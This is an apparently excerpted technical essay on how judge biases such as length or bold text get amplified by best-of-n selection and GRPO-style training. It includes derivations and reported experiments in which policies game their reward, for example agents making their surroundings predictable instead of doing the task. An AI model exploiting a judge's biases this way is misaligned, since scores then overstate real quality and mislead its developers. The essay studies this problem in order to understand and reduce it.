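More recent evidence also favours light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model, gave to answers to competition mathematics questions. In nine examples beyond the paper's original two, the whole distribution was irregular and often had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted the top 20% well.

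It is less clear how far to trust these tests. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a parametric model to the tail nor checked whether their estimates were stable. Gui and colleagues prove that any heavy-tailed component, however rare, eventually brings quality back to its starting average as n grows. They also prove that a fault affecting one answer in a million is almost invisible until n approaches a million, a limit that no statistical method removes. If the judge rewards length, one such fault could be a policy very occasionally repeating itself until it hits the length limit. The tests are therefore decent evidence about best-of-16 or best-of-1,024, but weak evidence about much harder selection.

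### Stagnation and decline

In the pass/fail example, a developer who draws too many answers wastes computation and gets more of the feature than anyone wanted. Quality stops improving, but the answers are no less likely to pass. More generally, if quality and the feature are independent, selecting for higher scores cannot push average quality below its starting level, whatever the shapes of the two distributions.

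The proof is short. Selection multiplies each answer's probability by a weight w(S) that averages one and never decreases as the score rises. For best-of-n, the weight is n U^(n−1). As before, the rise in a property's average is its covariance with the weight:

rise in quality = Cov(Q, w(Q + bF)).

Fix the feature at some value f. Independence means that Q keeps its usual distribution. Now take two answers with this f and with qualities Q and Q′. The better one has at least as large a weight, so

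(Q − Q′) × (w(Q + bf) − w(Q′ + bf)) ≥ 0.

The covariance between quality and weight at F = f is half the average of this product, so it can't be negative. Average quality is the same at every f, so the full covariance is the average of these covariances over f, and it can't be negative either.

This inequality, due to Chebyshev, compares each n only with no selection, not n = 100 with n = 10. So it allows the heavy-tailed case, where quality peaks and then sinks back to its starting level. Ruling out a peak requires a further condition on the error. Gui and colleagues extend their result for normal error by showing that average quality never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of quality, if and only if the logarithm of the error's density is concave. Exponential and logistic errors also meet this condition.

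Average quality can therefore fall below its start only if the feature and quality are connected. In the simplest case, the feature lowers quality, as when padding crowds out content. If each unit of F in the pass/fail example lowers quality by 0.05 points and the judge adds 0.15, the score still rises by 0.1 per unit, so the same answers win as before. But instead of levelling off, average quality now peaks at seven draws, 0.448 points above its start, then slowly declines to a gain of 0.348 by 1,024 draws. It would drop below its start only once the average F passed 10, which no feasible number of draws would achieve.

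Dependence between quality and the feature can do much more harm, even when the two are uncorrelated. Suppose b is still 0.1 and F averages zero among both passing and failing answers, but its standard deviation is 1 among those that pass and 5 among those that fail. A few failing answers then get very large bonuses. The pass rate rises from 50% to 94% at seven draws, then falls to 77% at 64 and about 10% at 1,024.

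Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. With normal scores, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero if wrong answers score lower on average but vary more. They estimate the scale of the turnover as

n* = exp[(gap between the averages)² / (2 × (gap between the standard deviations)²)].

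For the example above, this gives 23, while the exact peak is seven, so it is only a rough guide. Yano and colleagues then used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If the independence assumption held, both groups' scores would have the same spread, so real judges seem to break it in the harmful direction. Some of the extra spread may reflect credit for partly correct work, which a pass/fail measure of quality ignores.

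Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that quality and error are independent in two settings. For jointly normal quality and error, they confirm that selection keeps raising quality if quality varies more than the error, an outcome they call benign. In the other setting, quality can't fall below zero, the error is heavy-tailed, and extreme errors occur mostly in poor answers. Selection then drives average quality down to zero. It does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a light tail gives no protection once the error is tied to low quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which quality has no lower limit and selection lowers it indefinitely. In that case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, and only the heaviness of its tail differs, so a developer who checked the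 judge's average error and its spread at each level would find nothing wrong.

Dependence between error and quality probably also explains the declines that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues infer this because reward models appear light-tailed, and light-tailed error that was independent of quality would not lower it. They acknowledge other possible explanations, including heavy tails in OpenAI's own reward models.

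Gui and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt. In six combinations, all on the same programming benchmark, the top eighth of answers by score were correct less often than the average answer. This didn't happen on the other four tasks, which covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and following instructions. For three of the six reward models, choosing the top-scoring program was worse than picking one at random, and accuracy kept falling as n grew. For one of them, InternLM2-7B, best-of-32 lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. By the covariance proof, independent error can't cause this, so these models' errors must depend on whether the program works.

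### How often can quality turn?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets harder. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall without recovering, or fall and then rise.

The theorem makes three assumptions. First, for any two strengths of selection, the ratio of the stronger one's density to the weaker one's must rise with the score, so that harder selection shifts probability towards higher scores. Second, the rate at which an answer's log-probability changes with the strength of selection must also rise with the score. Best-of-n meets both conditions, since the density of the winner's quantile u is n u^(n−1). Third, true reward must be bounded, and Khalaf and colleagues shift it so that it is never negative.

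As stated, this is too broad, because a bounded true reward can go up and down several times across the range of scores. Suppose answers between the 90th and 99th percentiles of score pass, those between the 99th and 99.99th fail, those above that pass, and everything below the 90th fails. The chance that the winner passes is

0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ + 1 − 0.9999ⁿ,

which is 9% for one draw, 70% for 20, 10% for 1,000 and nearly 100% for 100,000. Quality has turned twice.

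Gui and colleagues give a condition under which the quality of best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. The condition is that average quality, plotted against the score's rank among the starting policy's answers, turns at most once. This is sufficient because the quality of best-of-n can't turn more often than that curve does. Whether the condition holds depends on the judge and the policy, not on best-of-n. When the curve has a single peak, a developer can stop at the first n where another draw no longer helps, because no larger n will do better.

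It is uncertain whether natural error distributions produce extra turns. El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed average quality for a log-normal error and found a rise, a fall and a second, higher rise, but they had no proof and warned that the numerical results might be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, it can't last. A log-normal distribution has a heavy tail, and theorems by Kwa and colleagues and by Gui and colleagues show that bounded quality must then eventually return to its starting average.

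## What does reinforcement learning add?

In the pass/fail example, best-of-n needs about four million answers to a prompt before the bonus supplies half of the gain. Reinforcement learning can reach that point with far fewer because it changes the policy and then samples from the changed version. Without practical obstacles, such training would lead to the ideal KL-penalised policy. Practical algorithms depart from this ideal, commonly by dividing scores by their standard deviation within a group, which can make a tiny bias much more influential.

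### The ideal policy as a series of small steps

The ideal policy weights answers by exp(λS). Since exp((λ + δ)S) = exp(λS) × exp(δS), raising λ by a small amount δ multiplies the current probabilities by exp(δS), apart from rescaling. Each small increase in optimisation therefore changes the current policy in the same way that the first one changed the starting policy.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the ideal policy changes the average of any bounded property g of the answers by

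Cov(g, exp(λS)) / (average of exp(λS)),

with both terms taken over the starting policy's answers. For a small step δ from the current policy, exp(δS) is close to 1 + δS, and the change becomes δ × Cov(g, S). Therefore

rate of rise in average g = Cov_λ(g, S),

where the subscript means that the covariance is among answers from the policy at strength λ. The weak-optimisation formula used earlier is this rate at λ = 0. The result also holds for unbounded properties, such as a normal feature, as long as the averages exist.

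If quality and the feature start out independent, they stay independent under this reweighting, because exp(λ(Q + bF)) splits into one factor that depends only on Q and another that depends only on F. The rates are then simple:

rate of rise in quality = Var_λ(Q)

rate of rise in bonus = b² Var_λ(F)

marginal bias share = b² Var_λ(F) / (Var_λ(Q) + b² Var_λ(F)).

This is the best-of-n formula for normal distributions, except that the variances are now those of the current policy, so they can change during training. The marginal share grows exactly when the variance of quality shrinks proportionally faster than the variance of the feature.

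If both are normal, exponential reweighting shifts their means but leaves their variances unchanged, so the share in the standard example stays at 3.8% at any λ. Ideal training on normal distributions is no more prone to bias than best-of-n.

For other shapes, the direction of change depends on skew. The variance of quality changes at a rate equal to its third central moment, the average cubed distance from the mean. Near a ceiling, most answers are good and a few are much worse, so this moment is negative and the variance shrinks. The variance of the feature changes at b times its own third central moment. A small b therefore makes the feature matter less at first but also makes its spread last longer.

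A feature's spread can also grow during training. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift in a yes-or-no behaviour is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its starting frequency. If 1% of answers have a closing summary, p(1 − p) is 0.0099. It is 25 times larger when half of answers have one, then falls as summaries become universal. With b = 0.1, going from 1% to 50% takes λ = 46, so training could run for a fairly long time before this bias became visible.

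### The pass/fail example under training

Take the same prompt as before: half of the starting answers pass, F is standard normal, and b = 0.1. At strength λ, the pass rate is

p = exp(λ) / (1 + exp(λ)),

and F is still normal with a standard deviation of one, but centred on 0.1λ. The bonus has therefore risen by 0.01λ points. The marginal shares in this table are the instantaneous values at each λ.

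| λ | Pass rate | Average F | Cumulative bias share | Marginal bias share | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | – | 3.8% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.10 | 4.1% | 4.8% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.20 | 5.0% | 8.7% | 0.35 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.46 | 8.6% | 50% | 0.74 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 1.00 | 17% | over 99% | 1.19 |
| 50 | 100% | 5.00 | 50% | 100% | 13.2 |

The variance of quality is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, and the variance of the bonus stays at 0.01. The two become equal at the marginal crossover, when the pass rate reaches 99% at λ = 4.6. By then the policy has moved only 0.74 nats from its start, and bias has supplied only about 9% of the total gain.

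The cumulative crossover comes much later, at λ = 50, when the bonus has also risen by 0.5 points. By then the feature has moved five of its original standard deviations, and the policy has moved about 13 nats. Nearly all of that distance comes from the feature, since getting every answer to pass requires only 0.69 nats.

At equal KL divergence, ideal training and best-of-n give nearly the same split. Best-of-16 moves the answers 1.84 nats, with a cumulative bias share of 22%, and ideal training that moves them equally far has a share of 23%. Best-of-n needs four million draws to reach the cumulative crossover, which corresponds to about 14 nats, close to the 13 nats for ideal training. So the ideal policy is not inherently more biased at a given distance from the start, but training changes how much computation it takes to go that far.

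The shape of the bonus matters too. If the bonus is exponential instead of normal, with the same initial standard deviation of 0.1 points, its spread grows under reweighting, because its average and standard deviation both equal 1/(10 − λ). The marginal crossover then comes at λ = 3.6 and the cumulative one at λ = 8.3, after only 3.9 nats. At λ = 10 the average bonus becomes infinite, and the penalty no longer limits how far the policy moves. A real feature has some limit, so its average bonus would stay finite, but the crossover could still come early.

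In an idealised version of training without a KL penalty, each update multiplies an answer's probability by exp(η × score) for some small step size η. After t updates, the policy is the ideal policy with λ = ηt. Since λ grows with each update, the policy passes through every row of the table unless the developer stops training.

### Sampling again from the updated policy

An answer five standard deviations above the mean in the feature has a probability of about three in ten million under the starting policy. Best-of-n can select such an answer only if it draws one, so it would usually need a single sample of millions of answers.

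Training can split selection into rounds. Suppose that in each round the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, the judge picks the best, and the policy learns to reproduce the distribution of winners exactly. The second round's winner is then the best of eight answers that each match the best of eight original draws, so it has the same distribution as the best of 64 original draws. Seven rounds are equivalent to best-of-2,097,152 and eight to best-of-16,777,216. Eight rounds therefore use 64 answers per prompt to pass a point that would take four million in a single round.

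Training can shift the feature faster than exact imitation does. Exact imitation narrows the feature's spread, because the winners of each round resemble one another more than the original answers did. If training moved the centre of the feature and left its spread unchanged, each round after the first would add about 1.4 standard deviations, and four rounds would be enough. In practice the policy also generalises between prompts. If bold text wins on a thousand prompts, the policy will probably use more of it on the next one, even without training on that prompt.

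The same thing happens with a KL penalty if the developer periodically resets the reference to the latest policy. The strengths add up, because reweighting by exp(λ₁S) and then by exp(λ₂S) is the same as reweighting once with λ₁ + λ₂. Eleven rounds at λ = 4.6, each of which looks modest, are equivalent to one round at λ = 50.6.

Real algorithms only approximate this reweighting, and one way they differ from it protects against some biases. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes policy-gradient training, the family to which GRPO belongs. In this kind of training, an answer's direct effect on its own probability is its advantage multiplied by its current probability. An extremely rare answer with a huge bonus therefore has little effect on a policy-gradient update, although the ideal policy would eventually find it. Shang and colleagues prove that if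 a judge errs only on sufficiently improbable answers, training with those errors stays close to training without them. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and a simple type of policy, and the probability threshold shrinks exponentially with training time.

This protects against a bias that only strange, isolated outputs can exploit. It offers little protection against a graded feature such as length or the number of bold phrases, because the policy can move toward the extreme gradually. Answers with slightly more bold phrases are already common, and once they become typical, answers with even more are no longer rare.

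Shang and colleagues also find that an error usually does no harm if the resulting score is still below the starting policy's average. In the pass/fail example, a failing answer with a bonus of 0.2 scores well below the average of 0.5, so early training makes it less likely despite the bonus. This is another reason the bias has little influence until most answers pass.

Selection on bold text stops if every answer has the same amount of it, however large b is. Training tends to make a policy's answers more alike. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO reduced the average number of distinct answers on a diversity benchmark from 5.28 to 2.08 for one Llama model. The measure counts differences in meaning, so it doesn't show whether length or formatting became equally uniform. The outcome depends on whether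 answers become uniform first in quality or in the feature, and this varies greatly between features.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

The rescaled score that GRPO gives an answer within its prompt's group is the group-normalised advantage:

A = (S − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

The advantage sets how strongly the update pushes that answer's probability up or down. Suppose eight answers are all correct and contain 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 5 bold phrases. With b = 0.1, their scores differ by at most half a point. The mean number of phrases is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the plainest answer gets an advantage of −1.41 and the boldest gets +2.12. With b = 0.001 the scores are almost identical, but the advantages are still −1.41 and +2.12. In symbols, when all the answers have the same quality,

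A = b(F − mean F) / (b × standard deviation of F) = (F − mean F) / (standard deviation of F),

and b has disappeared.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) proves this cancellation for groups in which every answer fails, and the algebra is the same when every answer passes. The cancellation requires the small term to be the main source of differences within the group. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero (10⁻⁶ in Wang's software), so b must be large enough for the spread in scores to far exceed that constant, as nearly all measurable biases would be.

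Groups of answers with equal quality are common once the policy is good. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, give eight as a typical group size. (The bias in their title is a statistical error in the estimated advantage, not a judge's bias.) All eight answers are correct 66% of the time at a pass rate of 95%, and 92% of the time at a pass rate of 99%. Hard prompts have the same problem, since all eight answers fail 66% of the time at a pass rate of 5%.

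An exact checker gives every answer in these tied groups the same score, so the policy learns nothing from them. *PAPO* (2026) found that their share rose from about 40% to 69% while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. If a judge with a slight bias toward bold text had scored the same answers, most of those groups could have produced a full-size training signal favouring it.

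In groups with both passes and failures, the standard deviation of the pass/fail scores can't be very small. If k of the G answers pass, it is √(k(G − k))/G (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). For eight answers it is between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it magnifies the scores two- to threefold. In a tied group where F has a standard deviation of one, division magnifies the bonus about tenfold when b = 0.1 and about a thousandfold when b = 0.001. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) give a similar minimum of 0.24 for mixed groups of up to 16 answers and point out that continuous rewards have no such minimum.

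Within any one group, the division scales quality and the bonus by the same factor. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the parts of the reward are independent and the group is very large, each part's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. For the bonus, the square of this correlation is b²σ_F²/σ_S², the same as the marginal bias share without normalisation. The division does harm across groups, because it gives a tied group about as much weight as a mixed one, although only the mixed group contains any information about quality.

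The next table compares the marginal bias share with and without the division, averaged over many groups of eight in the pass/fail example. The feature's standard deviation is still one.

| Pass rate | b = 0.1, no division | b = 0.1, with division | b = 0.01, no division | b = 0.01, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17% | 37% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 99% | 50% | 77% | 1% | 24% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 97% | 9% | 77% |

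When half of the answers pass, ties are so rare that the division barely changes the share. For b = 0.1, the division moves the marginal crossover only from a pass rate of 99% to about 97%. The effect is far larger for b = 0.01. Without the division, a tenfold smaller bonus contributes a hundredfold less to the score, because the contribution is proportional to b². The division makes the feature move equally fast in tied groups whatever the value of b, so the contribution falls only tenfold.

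That also limits what the cancellation implies about the bias share. A bonus of 0.001 points can push the policy towards bold text as quickly as one of 0.1, but each bold phrase still adds only 0.001 points to the score. The answers could change drastically while bias accounted for a small part of the gain in score. For tiny biases, a developer would learn more from tracking the feature than from calculating the bias share.

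The division also speeds up late training, because the same step size produces a larger change in the policy as the scores within a group become more alike. For the pass/fail prompt with b = 0.1 and very large groups, the cumulative crossover without the division takes 11 times as many updates as the marginal crossover, but only about four times as many with it.

### What happens when developers remove the division

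GRPO without the division, usually called Dr. GRPO, allows a direct test. The clearest experiments so far used small hand-written rewards instead of a biased judge. These rewards have the same mathematical role as bF, though their designers knew exactly what they were adding.

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A correct answer earned one point, and a length penalty took off up to 0.3 points. When every answer in a group was wrong, the shortest therefore scored best. After 40 updates of ordinary GRPO, accuracy had fallen from about 72% to an average of 8% over four runs, and the answers had shrunk to between 3 and 18 tokens. When GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, accuracy ended at 72%.

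Yu's arithmetic for a typical all-wrong group explains the difference. The penalties range from 0.05 to 0.30 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Dividing by the standard deviation produces advantages of about ±1.4. Without division they are about ±0.12, roughly a sixth of the ±0.7 typical of a group with both right and wrong answers. Reducing the maximum penalty from 0.3 to 0.1 points did not prevent the collapse, which is expected if division cancels the coefficient. On harder problems with a larger model, accuracy fell to zero with division and rose from 51% to 68% without it, though each result comes from a single run.

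Yu also tried filtering out tied groups, a common practice for right-or-wrong rewards. Filtering on correctness worked, with a final accuracy of 75%. With filtering on the total score, accuracy fell to 4%, because the length penalty created score differences within groups that were tied on correctness. A developer who relies on a judge may have only the total score to filter on.

Magnification alone did not cause the collapse. When Yu reversed the length term so that the longest wrong answers scored best, accuracy ended at 74%. A small reward for correct formatting also did no visible damage. These were single runs of 40 updates, but they fit the earlier result that a feature can lower quality only if the two are connected. Extreme brevity removes the reasoning and eventually the answer, whereas padding can leave both intact. Much of the 8% figure therefore reflects the choice of feature,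 and a bias toward bold text would be unlikely to cause a similar collapse.

Wang's experiments support the cancellation more directly. Wang trained agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and added a small reward for correctly predicting what the agent would observe next. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about 7, 9 and 7, with no trend across the tenfold range. All three runs ended with success rates of 1% or less. The agents had learned to make their surroundings predictable instead of completing the task. Removing only the division restored the success rate to that of training without the added reward. Wang also proves the converse, that the added reward contributes nothing to the advantage once it stops varying within a group.

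Neither experiment tested an all-correct group with a judge's bonus. The same algebra applies, but the consequences may be milder. In an all-wrong group, the policy isn't rewarded for keeping any part of its answers, while in an all-correct group, an answer that becomes wrong immediately scores a point less than the others.

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about learned judges in image generation. Reward models gave similar images nearly equal scores, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turned the small gaps into large advantages. Scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated under one reward model and unnaturally dark under another. The paper replaces scores with each image's win rate against the rest of its group and reports less reward hacking. It is hard to see why this should help against a perfectly consistent bias. If eight images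 were equally good, a judge that even slightly favored darkness would pick the darkest in every comparison, and b would cancel again. The improvement may come from using a judge with fewer biases or from handling noise better.

### When the division is not to blame

Removing the division doesn't change the ideal policy's behaviour, including its crossovers, so it can't help if the score itself favours the wrong answers. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, study rewards that add correctness to something easier, such as brevity. In their simplified model, one kind of answer always earns the easy reward, and the other earns the correctness reward less reliably. GRPO, Dr. GRPO and exact policy gradients all first make the correct behaviour more common, then switch to the easy one, which has the higher average score. In their language-model experiments, lowering the weight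 on the easy reward delayed the switch but didn't prevent it. This case is harsher than that of an independent feature, because the easy behaviour competes with correctness.

Ichihara and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO helped partially when they trained models to translate English into readable Japanese. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores, so readability dominated. With GRPO, one Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and some outputs contained no Japanese at all. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model to the original only 36% of the time with GRPO and 43% with Dr. GRPO. When the same model was trained to translate into Chinese, Dr. GRPO did worse than GRPO, at 28% against 33%. When a feature varies more than quality within ordinary groups, the bias share is already large before any division.

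The division also has benefits. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, with rewards for correctness and format. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the correct format. Without the division, none did, though average accuracy was about the same. Perhaps the division was magnifying a small signal from a secondary reward that the developers wanted, but it would magnify a bias in the same way.

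Removing it also doesn't guarantee that a small bonus will stay small. Wei and colleagues note that popular optimisers such as AdamW make updates largely insensitive to the size of the gradient. If nearly every group in a batch were tied, the bonus would supply most of the gradient, and the optimiser could gradually scale the bonus's effect back up. Having enough mixed groups prevents this, but that becomes less likely as the pass rate approaches 100%.

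### Noise in tied groups

Several studies that recommend removing the division are about random noise, so they are only indirect evidence about bias. Li, Zhang and colleagues model a reward as true quality plus noise and point out that division magnifies the noise when answers are of similar quality. They used a learned reward model to train a Llama model with and without the division. Removing it raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative writing prompts from another benchmark, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. Removing the division made little difference in mathematics, where the rewards were exact. The reward model may well have had biases too, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of noise.

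Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, report a more extreme case in a film recommender. Its reward was the fraction of human respondents who had named a title. If one list contained a title named by one respondent out of 40 and the other lists contained no named titles, division made that title count as much as one named by all 40. In one run the KL divergence jumped from 0.6 to 47. They describe this magnification as a worst case, and another model trained normally on the same kind of reward after they added a control on length. *AlphaBet* (2026) found that division made a forecasting model's probabilities too extreme but left its accuracy about the same. In that case division distorted the training target, and neither noise nor a judge's preference was involved.

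Noise actually protects against a small bias in tied groups. Let the judge's score include a random error with standard deviation τ. In a tied group the scores then have a standard deviation of √(b²σ_F² + τ²), and the part of the advantage that follows the feature shrinks by the factor

bσ_F / √(b²σ_F² + τ²).

With bσ_F = 0.1 and τ = 1, the factor is about 0.1, so the feature moves about a tenth as fast as it would under a noiseless judge. When τ is much larger than bσ_F, the factor is nearly proportional to b, and a smaller bias again moves the feature more slowly. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives the chance that an advantage keeps the correct sign despite noise. Applied to the bonus in a tied group of eight, the formula gives an answer one standard deviation bolder than average a 54% chance of a positive advantage when τ = 1, and an 86% chance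 when τ = 0.1.

In the pass/fail example, moderate noise undoes most of the effect. At a pass rate of 95% and b = 0.1, a random error of 0.3 points cuts the marginal bias share under division from 37% to about 22%, not far above the 17% without division. The noise also slows the learning of quality. Because a 54% chance is still better than even, the push towards bold text accumulates over thousands of groups, while the random errors largely average out.

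Some judges have too little random noise for this to help. Zheng and colleagues asked three language-model judges to score travel plans repeatedly at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, and Gemini-3-Flash gave the same score every time. When they changed only the presentation of a plan for eight travellers, for example by reordering or rephrasing it, Gemini-3-Flash's scores for medium- and high-quality plans had a standard deviation of about 1.2 to 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. They treat this variation as noise, which is reasonable if each answer's presentation is accidental. But a policy in training can learn which presentation scores higher, and any part of the variation that favours the same wording across prompts would then act as a bias.

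## What makes a feature cheap to vary?

Zhang and colleagues assert that format is easier to change than quality, but they don't measure how much easier, and "easier" could mean three things. The policy's answers to a prompt may already differ widely in the feature. Raising the feature's average may require little KL divergence. The policy may also learn the feature quickly, because a single habit such as "use more bold" earns the bonus on every prompt. The first two are the same property, but the third is separate and there is less evidence for it.

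### The price of a shift in nats

Suppose the feature follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ_F among the starting policy's answers to a prompt, and training raises the mean by D without changing the spread. The logarithm of how much likelier a value F has become is

[2D(F − m) − D²] / (2σ_F²).

Among the new answers F − m averages D, so the average of this logarithm, which is the KL divergence, is

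(D/σ_F)² / 2.

If the number of bold phrases per answer has a standard deviation of two, raising the average by two requires a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. If the standard deviation is half a phrase, the same change requires 8 nats. For distributions of other shapes, the formula closely approximates the smallest possible divergence as long as the shift is small.

Raising a score through the bonus usually takes more nats than raising it through quality. Gaining x points through quality takes x²/(2σ_Q²) nats. Gaining them through the bonus requires a shift of x/b units, which takes x²/(2b²σ_F²) nats. With b = 0.2 and σ_Q = σ_F = 1, one point takes 0.5 nats through quality and 12.5 nats through bold text. Ideal training still uses some bold text, because the first small shift in anything takes almost no nats. It raises both until another nat would add the same number of points either way, which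 gives bold text 1/26 of the gain, or 3.8%. If σ_F is 5, a point takes 0.5 nats by either route and the gain splits evenly.

There is a limit to how much KL divergence from the original policy is needed to make a yes-or-no habit more common. Making it universal takes log(1/p) nats, where p is the fraction of the original policy's answers that already have it. That is 0.7 nats for a habit in half of the answers, 4.6 for one in a hundred and 13.8 for one in a million. A large enough bonus can therefore make even a very rare habit common in the ideal policy, although policy-gradient training may never find it, for the reason Shang and colleagues gave.

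### Why the shape of the costs matters

KL divergence isn't the only thing in short supply. A developer can run out of training updates, and an answer can run out of words. To cover other kinds of cost, let training raise quality by q points and the feature by f units, at a cost of

½c_Q q² + ½c_F f².

Maximising q + bf minus 1/λ times this cost gives q = λ/c_Q and f = λb/c_F. The bonus then contributes λb²/c_F points, which is more than quality contributes when

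c_F < b²c_Q.

At b = 0.2, the penalty for moving the feature has to be 25 times smaller than the penalty for moving quality. The weight b enters twice because a small b makes training move the feature less and also makes each unit of movement add less to the judge's score. For the KL penalty with normal distributions, c_Q is 1/σ_Q² and c_F is 1/σ_F², so the feature's spread has to be five times as wide as quality's. The optimisation strength λ cancels, so the bias share stays constant as λ changes, as it did for best-of-n on normal distributions.

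Now suppose instead that costs are linear and come out of one shared budget, so that c_Q q + c_F f can't exceed some fixed amount. A unit of budget buys 1/c_Q points of quality or b/c_F points of bonus, however much has already gone to either. There is no reason to mix them. All the effort switches to the feature once

c_F < bc_Q,

which at b = 0.2 means only five times cheaper. A strict word limit works roughly like this if each sentence of padding displaces a sentence of content.

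Quadratic and linear costs are two cases of a more general rule. If the costs are c_Q q^k/k and c_F f^k/k for some power k above one, the bonus contributes more than quality when c_F < b^k c_Q. As k approaches one, the feature needs a smaller cost advantage to meet this condition, and the bias share changes more abruptly around the threshold. The table gives the bias share at b = 0.2.

| How many times cheaper the feature is | Quadratic costs | k = 1.5 | Linear costs, shared budget |
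|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same cost) | 3.8% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 4 | 14% | 11% | 0% |
| 6 | 19% | 22% | 100% |
| 25 | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| 100 | 80% | 99% | 100% |

A feature six times cheaper than quality is thus either a minor nuisance or the whole of the gain, depending on an assumption that few people would think to state. (The ratio depends on the units of the feature, but the comparison doesn't, because changing the units changes b and c_F together.)

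None of these columns depends on λ, because the costs of quality and the feature have the same shape. If the cost of quality rises more steeply than the cost of the feature, the bias share grows with optimisation, even when the feature isn't cheap to vary. For example, suppose the cost of quality is cubic and the cost of the feature is quadratic, with c_Q = c_F = 1 and b = 0.2. Quality then rises by √λ and the bonus by 0.04λ, so the bias share is 3.8% at λ = 1, 29% at λ = 100 and 50% at λ = 625.

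The ceiling in the pass/fail example is an extreme case. Raising the pass rate from 50% to 75% requires 0.13 nats of KL divergence, or about 0.5 nats per unit of quality. Going from 99% to 100% requires 5.6 nats per unit, and once the pass rate reaches 100%, no amount of KL divergence can raise quality further. The KL divergence needed per unit of the feature also rises, but it always stays finite.

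### Economic models of the same problem

The all-or-nothing switch is well known in economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many contracts pay a fixed sum even when the employer could measure part of the work. In their main model, a worker divides attention among tasks, and the effort depends only on the total, so moving an hour from one task to another takes no extra effort. In one example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to focus entirely on finishing on time. If the unmeasured work is essential, the best contract has no bonus.

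A slightly biased judge is a milder case because it does reward quality, and at a higher rate than it rewards the feature, so the feature has to be 1/b times easier to vary than quality before the switch happens. The fixed wage applies less well here, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work willingly without incentives, whereas a policy that receives the same score for every answer learns nothing.

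They also show how much depends on the assumption about cost. If the cost of each task depends only on the effort that goes into it, paying for one task doesn't draw effort away from the others, and the employer can set each bonus separately. Effort on one task can even make another easier. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach higher-order thinking, rewarding test scores would be more attractive than critics usually suggest. Similarly, if adding headings, for example, led a language model to organise its material better, rewarding headings would also raise quality.

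Another line of work asks what gaming does to the information in a score. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study people who differ both in their natural action (what they would do if nobody were judging them) and in how cheaply they can inflate it. As the stakes rise, what they do reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. A companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), has a simple version:

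x = η + mβγ.

Here x is what the evaluator observes, η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, β is the weight the evaluator puts on x, and m measures how easy x is to manipulate. The formula follows from a quadratic cost of inflating x. If η and γ are uncorrelated, the fraction of the variance in x that comes from merit is

σ_η² / (σ_η² + m²β²σ_γ²).

When m and both standard deviations equal one, it is 80% at β = 0.5, 50% at β = 1 and 20% at β = 2.

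This looks like the variance-share formula for best-of-n, with mβ in place of b. Unlike b, which is a fixed property of the judge, mβ grows with the stakes because people respond to being judged. The gaming share therefore rises with the stakes even though both costs and distributions keep their shape. Gaming distorts the ranking because people differ in their ability to do it. If everyone could inflate x equally well, all the scores would rise together and the ranking would still reflect merit, just as a judge's taste for bold text can't affect a choice among equally bold answers.

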